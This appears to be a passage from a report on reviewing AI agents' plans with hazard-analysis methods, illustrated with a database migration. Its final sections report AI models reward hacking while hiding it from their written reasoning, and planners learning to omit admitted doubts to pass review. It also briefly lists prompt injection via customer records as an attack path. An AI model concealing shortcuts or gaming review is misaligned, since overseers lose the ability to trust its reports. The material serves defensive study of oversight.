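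Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, found a similar imbalance after planting nine defects in each of 47 public software design documents. A language model typically took about two minutes to review a document and produced an average of 23 findings. About 18 of these matched none of the planted defects, although some may have been real problems. Three reviews of the same document took less than six minutes altogether and produced about 69 findings, including duplicates. A person spending a minute on each would need more than an hour to read them.

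### Ninety real flaws and 990 false alarms

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 plans have a serious flaw. An automated check catches 90% of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound plans | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All plans | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only one flagged plan in 12 has a serious flaw. If each flagged plan takes ten minutes to investigate, the reviewers will spend 180 hours on them, including 165 on false alarms. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss a real warning too.

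In general, if *b* is the share of plans with a flaw, *s* the share of flawed plans that the check catches and *f* the share of sound plans that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is:

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters most. A check that caught every flawed plan would add only 10 to the 90 already found. Cutting *f* from 10% to 1% would remove 891 false alarms, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

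The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher. In the SIMMER kitchen test, between 29% and 56% of the plans that models wrote had latent failures. If 10% of the company's plans were flawed, half of the check's flags would be correct. The company therefore needs to estimate its own rate of flawed plans before it can tell how seriously to take a flag.

It also has to find out which alarms are false. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI auditors on several kinds of work, including reports of scientific results. One auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be free of errors. On closer reading, eight of the 12 flags pointed to real mistakes in how the researchers had prepared the reports.

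Clearer instructions can reduce false alarms, but they can also make an auditor miss more defective programs. When Dong gave the auditor a whole scientific problem but a program for only one step of it, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong reworded the task to focus on that step, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, and the share of defective programs flagged fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

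### Deciding what a person reads

Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose, and a sensible starting point is how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it:

| | The company can undo it | The company can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | The agent records the warning and continues | A person reviews similar warnings together |
| **Serious harm** | The agent continues only with a tested way back | A person reads the analysis before the step |

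A warning about shortened addresses would go in the bottom left cell at step 5 of the database plan, because the company could still switch the website back to the old database. At step 6, the warning would move to the bottom right cell.

Reversibility is often easier to establish than severity. Ordinary code can recognise a command that deletes data or sends a message outside the company, without using a model. Severity depends more on the circumstances. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly, which is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

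Reviewers can miss much of what a model finds if they see only the findings it rates as severe. In one of Dong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 110 defective programs eight times each. It flagged four of them when Dong counted only the findings it rated serious enough to block the program, and 59.1% when Dong counted every finding. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, from 3.3% to 34.0%. Dong didn't establish that the extra findings described the actual defects, but a reviewer who saw only the blocking findings couldn't have checked the others.

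Checking a random sample of the unflagged plans is a useful precaution, but it reveals little about rare flaws. In the example above, only ten of the 8,920 unflagged plans are flawed, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. If reviewers found no flaws in that sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged plans, or roughly 90, were flawed. The company could learn more by inserting plans with known flaws and counting how many reach a reviewer, though this tests only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to insert.

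### Running the same analysis again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a second run may find something the first missed. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, showed models everyday scenes that contained a danger and tested whether they would point it out unprompted. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, noticed about 30% of the dangers in a single pass through 128 sets of pictures. It noticed 87.5% of them at least once across 32 runs, and 91.4% at least once across 128 runs.

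These percentages correspond to 112 and 117 of the 128 sets, so the last 96 runs found only five more dangers. If every run had an independent 30% chance of finding each danger, 32 runs would have found practically all of them. Some dangers were evidently much harder for the model to detect than others.

Every scene contained a danger, so the results can't show how many false alarms the extra runs would cause. Suppose one run wrongly flags 10% of sound plans. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of 32 would flag a given sound plan would be 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%. The real figure would be lower, because the model would tend to repeat its false alarms as well as its omissions. But a company that investigated every flag could still have to investigate most of its plans.

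Dong measured the benefit and the drawback together on short programs that an AI had written. The defective programs had passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones.

| Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One, by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | About 4.5% |
| Eight, by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

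If the same rates applied to the 10,000 plans, reading each plan once would find about 11 of the 100 flawed plans and raise about 450 false alarms. Reading each plan eight times would find 30 and raise nearly 1,600 false alarms, or about 60 more for each additional flawed plan found. A company might accept that many false alarms when plans involve deleting customer data, but is unlikely to when they only involve renaming a file.

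Investigating only the risks that most runs agree on could reduce false alarms, but it would miss the dangers that a model notices only occasionally. Yuan and colleagues suggest a second stage in which a model verifies each proposed risk. When they gave two models the relevant piece of safety knowledge and asked whether anyone in the scene was ignoring it, the models recognised 68% to 93% of the dangers they had previously missed. The researchers didn't report how often the models would wrongly confirm a danger in a safe scene.

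Verification should work better when the second stage can consult the company's systems. If the first stage suggests that the backup may be in the account that step 6 deletes, the second can look up the backup's location instead of guessing again from the same six steps.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

The estimate of about 147 possible failures for Shebl's two hospital teams came from a method called capture-recapture, which works for any two separate analyses. If one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 15 and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

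*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five remain unlisted. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a slightly different version of the formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, which produces 29.5 here. The paper traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions. They couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects.

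As with the hospital teams, the estimate will be too low if some hazards are easier to find than others. It will also be too low if the analysts share blind spots.

Farrag's experiment shows how large the error can be, because the number of planted defects was known. These defects included 141 decisions that the developers had agreed on but that were missing from the design documents. Over three runs, a model that saw only the documents found 79 of these omissions every time, 19 some of the time and 43 never. On average, each run found 88 and each pair of runs shared 81.7. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate a total of about 95. Two runs together would have found about 94, so the analysis would look almost complete with about 47 omissions still to find.

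The model caught many of the remaining omissions when Farrag also gave it the conversation in which the developers had made the decisions. In 129 attempts at finding one of the 43 most difficult omissions, it succeeded 110 times.

The estimate can also be too high if nobody recognises that two descriptions refer to the same hazard. With lists of 20 and 15 hazards, an analyst who recognised only five of the ten matches would estimate a total of 60 instead of 30. Tetteh and colleagues' tool, which compared entries by their shared words, could easily cause this error.

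### Different models with the same blind spots

Analyses may not be independent even when they come from different companies' models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

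Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging how one sentence relates to another, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if the models were independent. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

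For two analysts, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each accepts it, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each has a 20% chance of accepting the false claim that the backup will survive step 6. If their errors were independent, both would accept it 4% of the time. This rises to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26.

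Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Mixing families reduced the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, and the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the backup example, halving one model's error rate would help more than mixing families, reducing shared errors to about 6% if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

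Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often a larger group will all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on pairwise correlations had predicted little more than 2%.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about opposite claims separately, which can catch some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. If two models both accept "the backup will survive step 6" and "step 6 will delete the backup", both must have made a mistake. But if both wrongly accept the first claim and reject the second, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

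Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data and had a language model and a rule-based program look for them. The program flagged 92 tables and the model flagged 65, but together they flagged 112. The model noticed some swapped columns and mixed units that the program missed, but none of the duplicated rows. For the database plan, a script that lists every account with permission to write to the old database would complement a model that reads the plan.

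### Whether a person should read the AI's list first

A human analyst can also share an AI's blind spots if the AI's list of hazards determines where the analyst looks. Siddique calls this narrowing of the search the "competence shadow" and describes four ways it can happen. The AI's categories influence what seems relevant. Checking the list takes time the analyst could have spent looking for other hazards. Analysts doubt hazards the AI didn't mention. Managers who see an AI finish in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis.

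Siddique compares four ways of working, assuming that a person alone would find 85% of hazards and an AI alone 65%:

| Arrangement | Predicted share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Three people and an AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis and the AI helps with formatting and cross-references | 84% |
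| A person makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These are calculations, and Siddique says that the values behind them are illustrative. For the first arrangement, the formula amounts to:

*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*kh*

The AI finds a share *a* of the hazards, and a person working alone would find a share *h*. After reading the AI's list, the person keeps only a fraction *k* of their ability to find hazards the AI missed. Siddique gets *k* by multiplying four assumed values, one for each cause of the shadow: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10. With *a* = 0.65 and *h* = 0.85, the AI and the person together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68% of the hazards.

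The formula is more useful for working out when reading the AI's list first would do harm. With these values of *a* and *h*, the result falls below the 85% a person would find alone only if *k* is less than about 0.67, which means reviewers would have to lose more than a third of their ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique assumes they lose 90%, but nobody has measured the true figure in hazard analysis.

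The other predictions are hard to compare with this one. The 88% is for three people, and the same formula gives 84% for one person. That is lower than the person would achieve alone, which is impossible when the combined list includes everything the person found. The 90% for making a list first leaves out time pressure, which Siddique says applies there too. With the same 40% cut in time as in the first arrangement, the prediction drops to about 67%. Siddique's ranking therefore depends as much on the time people get as on who goes first.

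Experiments with real teams provide some evidence on AI assistance, but not on the order in which people and AI should contribute. Siddique cites a field experiment in which AI assistance lowered 758 consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports better results from ten workshops with 54 people. Teams that could consult an AI listed a total of 96 risks of a companion chatbot, compared with 80 from teams without one, and raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, with little difference in quality. Some participants wanted to come up with their own ideas before using the AI, and one said that team members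 became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams with support from AI agents listed an average of 21.1 risks, and teams without it listed 15.6. Both groups listed the same number of immediate consequences, and the additional risks were all further down the chain of cause and effect. This is evidence that AI assistance doesn't always narrow a search. But the unassisted teams listed slightly more privacy and security risks, the category that would include the loss of the consent records.

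Researchers could test the competence shadow directly by giving teams plans with known flaws and having only some teams read the AI's list of flaws before writing their own. The most important result would be how many of the flaws missing from that list each group found.

Until someone runs that experiment, it remains a sensible precaution for reviewers to write their own list before reading the AI's when a plan has a serious, irreversible step. No company could do this for 10,000 plans, so most reviewers will see the AI's analysis first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises that could show whether such reviewers can still find hazards themselves. In one, they have 90 minutes to apply HAZOP guidewords to a system without automated help. In another, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis,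 without knowing how many there are. For the database plan, one planted error could be the claim that equal row counts prove the copy is correct.

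## Failures these techniques tend to miss

A reviewer can find an error planted in an analysis by reading it closely, but a hazard the analysis leaves out is harder to notice because there is no text about it to question.

### Missing branches

*Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice causes missing from a fault tree. Participants saw a tree of reasons a car might not start and estimated the share of failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants received a shorter tree that left out the starting and ignition systems and vandalism.

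People with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the three branches that the shorter tree left out. People with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

Someone who trusts whoever drew the tree might reasonably assume that an omitted branch is unimportant. That could explain part of the error, although ignition trouble is well known. An approver reading an AI's analysis of a database move has less everyday experience to compare it with, and may notice even fewer omissions.

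People in the experiment also judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. If an AI lists nine rows about pausing writes and one about deleting the old database, an approver may conclude that the pause is more dangerous.

Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø laboratory, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A general heading such as "other risks" isn't enough, because people put far too little under the similar heading "all other problems". An entry such as "not checked: which departments still use the old database" gives the approver something definite to ask about.

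### Comparing methods on the same system

It would help to know which technique misses the least. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA. In the experiment, 21 students derived safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used each technique once, on a different system each time.

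| Technique | Share of all requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but its three figures add up to 100%, so each seems to be the technique's share of all the requirements the students wrote down. A requirement that nobody thought of therefore wouldn't lower any technique's figure. The types in the second column come partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may favour STPA. Only one group applied each technique to each system, so a single strong group could have made a large difference.

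Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, or 30 different hazards in all. Thirteen of the FMEA's hazards matched 11 of STPA's, because two of the STPA entries were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. That leaves eight hazards that only the FMEA listed and 11 that only STPA listed. (The paper's diagram gives nine for STPA, but its table lists 11.)

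Some of the differences between the STPA and FMEA results fit the theory. Unnecessary automatic braking, which is a command given in the wrong circumstances, appeared only in the STPA results, while an attacker posing as one of the car's sensors appeared only in the FMEA results. Neither included a hazard from human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to people's small role in the system. But a driver might come to rely on the automatic brakes and pay less attention to the road.

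In Sulaman's comparison, one person did the FMEA and another did the STPA, so the differences between their results could come from the methods or the analysts. Shebl's two hospital teams both used FMEA and disagreed even more, so differences like Sulaman's don't by themselves show that the methods find different failures.

Leveson and colleagues also compared STPA with the standard aviation safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, particularly those involving software, people and operations. However, the comparison came from STPA's own developer, and an analyst who knows the results of an earlier study can find its gaps more easily.

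*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. It says that HAZOP and FMEA don't guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that only an approach based on the whole system can. STPA is such an approach, and Sulaman's STPA missed eight hazards. That is a reason to doubt the last claim, and to use two methods on a plan that could do serious, irreversible harm, preferably with a different person doing each.

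### Accidents that a hazard study didn't predict

Accidents provide a harder test, since investigators can check whether an earlier hazard study predicted what happened. According to Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, these checks commonly show that analysts had identified only about half of the important scenarios.

A HAZOP can find most of a plant's hazards and still have predicted only about half of its later accidents, because the company adds safeguards against the hazards it knows about. Suppose that a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios. A HAZOP finds 90 of them, and the company adds safeguards that prevent nine in ten of those accidents. The 90 known scenarios will then cause about as many accidents as nine unprotected ones, while the ten missed scenarios still cause accidents at the full rate. The HAZOP will have predicted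 about 9 of every 19 accidents, or 47%, even though it found 90% of the scenarios.

A researcher can avoid some of this distortion by following an analysis while a plant is built and used, as Taylor did at a chemical plant, instead of starting from an accident.

The Process Improvement Institute, an American consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, is more favourable. It says that when companies meet its conditions for a good study, the accidents that happen can be found in the HAZOP report. When a study missed a scenario, the client had usually declined to have startup, shutdown and maintenance procedures analysed. The consultancy sells these analyses, so independent figures would be more convincing, but its account raises a useful distinction between hazards that nobody identified and hazards that were in the report but still led to an accident.

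*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) describes how an analysis can miss an accident, or identify it without preventing it. The team may never have heard of the cause, or may think of the accident but decide that it isn't credible, especially at a plant that has run safely for years. After finding one serious hazard, the team may feel finished with that part of the plant and move on. Even when the team recommends a safeguard, managers may reject it, or the accident may happen before anyone installs it. Baybutt doesn't count how often each happens, so the list can't show which deserves the most attention.

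A team reviewing the database plan could easily stop too soon in this way. Someone discovers the billing job at step 2, and the team spends half an hour working out how to redirect it, then moves on feeling it has found what was wrong with the plan.

### Combinations and common causes

FMEA and HAZOP are weakest at finding accidents that happen only when several things go wrong together. A HAZOP team works through one node at a time, and Baybutt notes that this makes it harder to identify accidents whose causes lie in different nodes. Some teams add a "global node" for the whole plant, but this doesn't guarantee that they will find these accidents.

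Teams also tend to dismiss long chains of events as too unlikely. Baybutt points out that engineers design plants so that the worst accidents require several failures. The scenarios that teams dismiss most easily therefore include some of the most serious.

A chain of events is much more likely than it looks if one cause can produce several of them. Fault trees and searches for minimal cut sets can reveal this, provided the model includes what the components share. Engineering drawings often leave that information out. Elhosary and Moselhi note that the usual piping and instrumentation diagrams don't show where components are or how close together they are.

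For a plan, a short table of dependencies may be enough:

| Item | Storage account | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Old database | A | The company's engineers |
| Backup | A | AI agent |
| Copying script | – | AI agent |
| Checking script | – | AI agent |

Any entry that appears more than once, such as account A or the agent that wrote both scripts, is a possible common cause. An analyst could add columns for passwords, networks and suppliers, but would still miss a dependency that nobody thought to make a column for.

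### Harm from parts that work

FMEA, procedural HAZOP and SHERPA also have difficulty with harm from steps that work as written, which STPA looks for directly.

Sulaman and colleagues' results suggest that STPA has a modest advantage. Their percentages imply that the two analyses found five hazards involving interactions between components, three found by both methods and two by STPA alone. FMEA can evidently find some of these hazards, perhaps because an experienced analyst thinks about interactions even when the worksheet doesn't require it.

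A company that prefers FMEA could add the question "What harm could this step do if it works?" to each row. For step 6, the answer would have to cover everything that disappears with the old database.

### Facts outside the boundary

Every technique needs a boundary around what it analyses and can miss failures that lie outside it. Some exclusions are deliberate. Baybutt gives the example of studies for an American regulation that covers fires, explosions and toxic releases of listed chemicals. A team may leave out falls from ladders because the regulation doesn't require the study to cover them.

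Accidental exclusions are harder to deal with. The database plan has six steps, so an analyst naturally examines those steps. They don't include the billing job or the department that relies on the consent records.

HAZOP may be particularly likely to miss failures because its discussions are so detailed. Elhosary and Moselhi warn that these discussions can be too focused to catch problems with basic assumptions or outside influences. Baybutt (2014), in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies*, criticises the common practice of generating deviations from a short list of parameters such as flow and pressure. The team is likely to miss scenarios unless it considers everything the designers intended. The purposes of a database, for example, include proving who consented as well as storing rows.

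More documents won't necessarily solve the problem. Baybutt says teams can't read everything available, and mentions one published 46-page checklist. A language model can read far more than a team can, which helps if the billing job appears in some forgotten manual, but not if the only record of the job is a line in the settings of a system the model can't access.

The best fix is to search for connections that cross the boundary. For the database plan, the analyst could list every account with permission to read or write the old database, find out who owns each account, and ask them what they use it for. This search starts from the systems instead of the plan, so it could find users the planner had no information about.

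### A mistaken goal carried out correctly

These techniques can miss a wrong goal when the plan for reaching it is sound. Suppose the company wants to delete the old database to save money, but has a legal duty to keep old invoices for several years. An agent could copy the current records perfectly, check every one, keep a good backup for a month and then delete the invoices as the company asked.

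An FMEA would compare each step of the plan with its function, and a HAZOP would compare it with its intention. Both take the function or intention from the plan itself, so neither has a set step for questioning it. Premortems and STPA do better because they start from a failure or a loss. "The company broke the law" is a valid answer in a premortem, but someone still has to think of it.

People who haven't yet read the plan should list the possible losses. Once they know that the aim is to delete a database, they may concentrate on losses from deleting it badly. The analyst could also ask whoever requested the work what would make them regret it even if every step succeeded, and what would happen if the company did nothing, which is easy to overlook because no step in the plan represents it.

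### How the prompts apply to the four flaws

The table shows how directly each technique's prompts lead toward the flaws in the database plan. It is an illustration, not evidence of how well the techniques work, because the flaws are invented and it is much easier to find a prompt that fits a known flaw than to find the flaw.

| Technique | (a) Billing job | (b) Weak check | (c) Misplaced backup | (d) Consent records |
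|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Only if someone present knows or suspects | Yes, as a general worry | Weakly; people may test the backup and feel reassured | Only if the right person attends |
| FMEA | Yes, at step 2 | Yes, at step 4 | Weakly; the cause lies five steps later | No |
| Procedural HAZOP | Yes, through PART OF | Weakly; teams often skip checks | Yes, through AS WELL AS | Only through the optional MISSING |
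| SHERPA | If the analysis covers how the agent prepared the plan | Yes, through "wrong check" | If the analysis covers the choice of account | If the analysis covers what people told the planner |
| STPA | Yes, at "pause writes" | Yes, through missing feedback | Yes, at "delete" | Yes, but another department has the answer |

A "yes" means only that the technique prompts the analyst to ask a relevant question. An analyst who sees only the six steps can't answer that question for (a), (c) and (d). A company may therefore gain more from giving the analyst access to its systems and staff than from changing techniques.

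### Slow harm and many plans together

None of these techniques is well suited to harm that builds up gradually, partly because people get used to small deviations. Baybutt describes operators who come to accept temperatures above the normal limit because nothing bad has followed, until one such deviation starts a runaway reaction. The team may have discussed high temperature and dismissed it because of that experience.

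Analysing each plan separately can also miss harms that are negligible in every plan but serious in total. Suppose that each database move leaves one forgotten copy of customers' records, and that each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year. An approver might reasonably ignore that risk. After 200 moves, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, if the leaks are independent. If all the copies share a password, one theft could expose them all.

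The analyst needs to see all the plans together to notice this. A company could keep running totals of, for example, unattended copies, new permissions and exceptions to its rules, and set a limit for each. It could also apply STPA to the department that runs the agents. At that level, the analyst can identify "approve another move while old copies remain" as an unsafe control action, which does not appear in any single plan.

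Totals work only for quantities that somebody has decided to count. If hundreds of plans each make the billing system slightly harder for staff to understand, the combined harm may be real but have no obvious unit of measurement.

### Deliberate attack

Ordinary hazard analysis usually treats causes as accidental. An attacker chooses the weakest point and tries again after failing, so past accident rates are little help in estimating how likely an attack is to succeed.

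In Sulaman's FMEA, the analyst gave the attack the highest severity, 5 out of 5, but the lowest probability, 1 out of 5. With a detection rating of 3, its RPN was 15 out of a possible 125, while failures in switching between manual and automatic braking scored 80. The low probability may be right for an ordinary car today, but it could rise as soon as someone publishes a way to carry out the attack.

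STPA-Sec is a version of STPA for security. Analysts keep the losses and the control structure, but also ask how someone could deliberately cause an unsafe command or interfere with the feedback. For the database plan, they might ask who could:

- add text to a customer record that the agent mistakes for an instruction,
- make the check report success when the copy is bad,
- persuade the agent that the company no longer needs the backup.

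These techniques extend naturally to deliberate attacks, because a forged message that a backup succeeded can lead to the same deletion as an accidental one. Testing whether the backup can be restored would help in both cases. But the analyst still has to imagine what an attacker could do, and a restriction that stops accidents may be easy to evade on purpose. For instance, a rule that blocks emails containing the word "password" won't stop someone who spells it differently.

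Gutfraind and Bier recommend defences that work against many attacks, such as separating users from sensitive data, storing copies in different places and using several kinds of filter. They also suggest treating the language model itself as a possible adversary. For the company, this would mean denying the agent permission to delete backups, however good its reasons.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

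The last reason Baybutt gives for missing an accident is that it involves a phenomenon nobody has discovered yet. No list of guidewords or past errors can fully prepare a team for this. A premortem lets people speculate freely, but they mostly draw on things they have seen or read about.

Gutfraind and Bier instead discuss design strategies that don't require engineers to predict the failure. For example, builders give lifts and aircraft extra strength so that an unexpected load is unlikely to break them. Other strategies include several layers of defence, a safe state that the system enters when something looks wrong, early detection, and releasing a system in stages.

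For the database plan, the company could move 1% of its customers first, keep the old database read-only, and wait at least one full billing cycle before deleting anything. These steps would limit the damage from the weak check and the misplaced backup even if no analyst had found them. They might also expose the billing job, because it would report an error when it tried to write to the old database.

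Keeping the old database means paying for two systems and storing personal data in two places, which is itself a hazard. Waiting to delete it helps only if someone looks for problems in the meantime, and even then the company might not need a consent record for years. For some information, the only sound precaution is to require its owner's approval before deletion.

### When the planner and analyst share a blind spot

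An AI analyst can share the planner's blind spots even when the two models come from different companies. The two models may also make the same mistake because they received the same incomplete description, and then even an independent analyst would make it.

Baybutt describes a similar mistake by human teams. When two parts of a plant look alike, a team may copy the results from one to the other and overlook a small but important difference, such as a relief valve that only one of them has. A language model may similarly treat the company's database as a typical one. Most moves involve a website, a copy and a check, so the planner writes an ordinary plan, the analyst finds ordinary faults in it, and both miss what is unusual about this company.

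Baybutt's human teams know their own plant well but may not recognise a rare phenomenon from elsewhere. This is almost the opposite of a language model's weakness, so these teams complement a language model better than a second language model would.

If a company uses separate models as planner and analyst, it should give them different information. The planner might work from the request and the database's documentation, while the analyst starts from access permissions, old incident reports and a list of who owns what. Before seeing the plan, the analyst could write down what must remain true after the move. Any disagreement between the models would then be informative because they would have worked from different evidence.

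Researchers could test this by putting a false statement, such as "only the website uses this database", into the description that both models receive, then repeating the test with the analyst also given access to the real permissions. The difference in how often the analyst corrected the statement would show how much of the shared blind spot came from the information and how much from the models.

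### When planners learn to pass review

A review can also change the mix of plans that get approved. Suppose an agent writes 200 plans with the billing-job flaw, and half of them include the sentence "I haven't confirmed which programs write to the old database." The reviewer sends back 90 of these 100 plans, but only 20 of the 100 that don't mention this gap. Plans that don't mention it then make up 80 of the 90 approved plans, or 89%, compared with 50% of those submitted, even though the agent has learned nothing.

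If the company then trains its next planner on the approved plans, the planner will learn from examples that rarely contain such admissions. Training it directly to get approval could have a stronger effect, because it could improve its score by leaving out the sentence that reveals a flaw, which is usually easier than fixing the flaw.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case in a Google training run. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of its reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

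Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. A drop in shortcuts therefore doesn't explain why the model mentioned them less often. If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). The quoted passage also describes a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, in which the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change.

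The result supports part of the worry about plan review, because it shows that training can make a model admit to less misbehaviour without reducing the misbehaviour itself. A reviewer who counts admissions could mistake the drop for progress. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

This evidence applies less directly to plans. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and the penalty applied to private reasoning, not to a proposal that someone would approve. The model also still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. A planner can't hide the deletion of a database by leaving it out of the plan, because the executor carries out only what the plan contains. But it can leave out a doubt, an assumption or the reason for choosing a storage account, which are often what a reviewer most needs to know.

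The danger arises when the company uses approvals to train models, or when staff keep adjusting the agent's instructions until its plans pass. Ordinary review, such as sending back one plan with a question, doesn't train the model.

A model's explanations may become dishonest even when training doesn't penalize it for admitting to shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on training runs in which openly available models learned to take shortcuts. Researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. The penalty didn't target admissions, but a model trained with it took shortcuts while its reasoning described really solving the problem.

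A company can reduce the incentive to leave things out by treating an admitted doubt as a request for information. The sentence about unconfirmed programs should lead someone to check permissions, and shouldn't count against the planner. If the company trains planners, it can score them on what happens when their plans run on a copy of its systems, including flaws that appear later. It should also keep at least one reviewer and one set of planted flaws out of training. If the usual reviewer's ratings of the plans keep improving but the held-out reviewer's don't, the planner is probably learning to satisfy the review.
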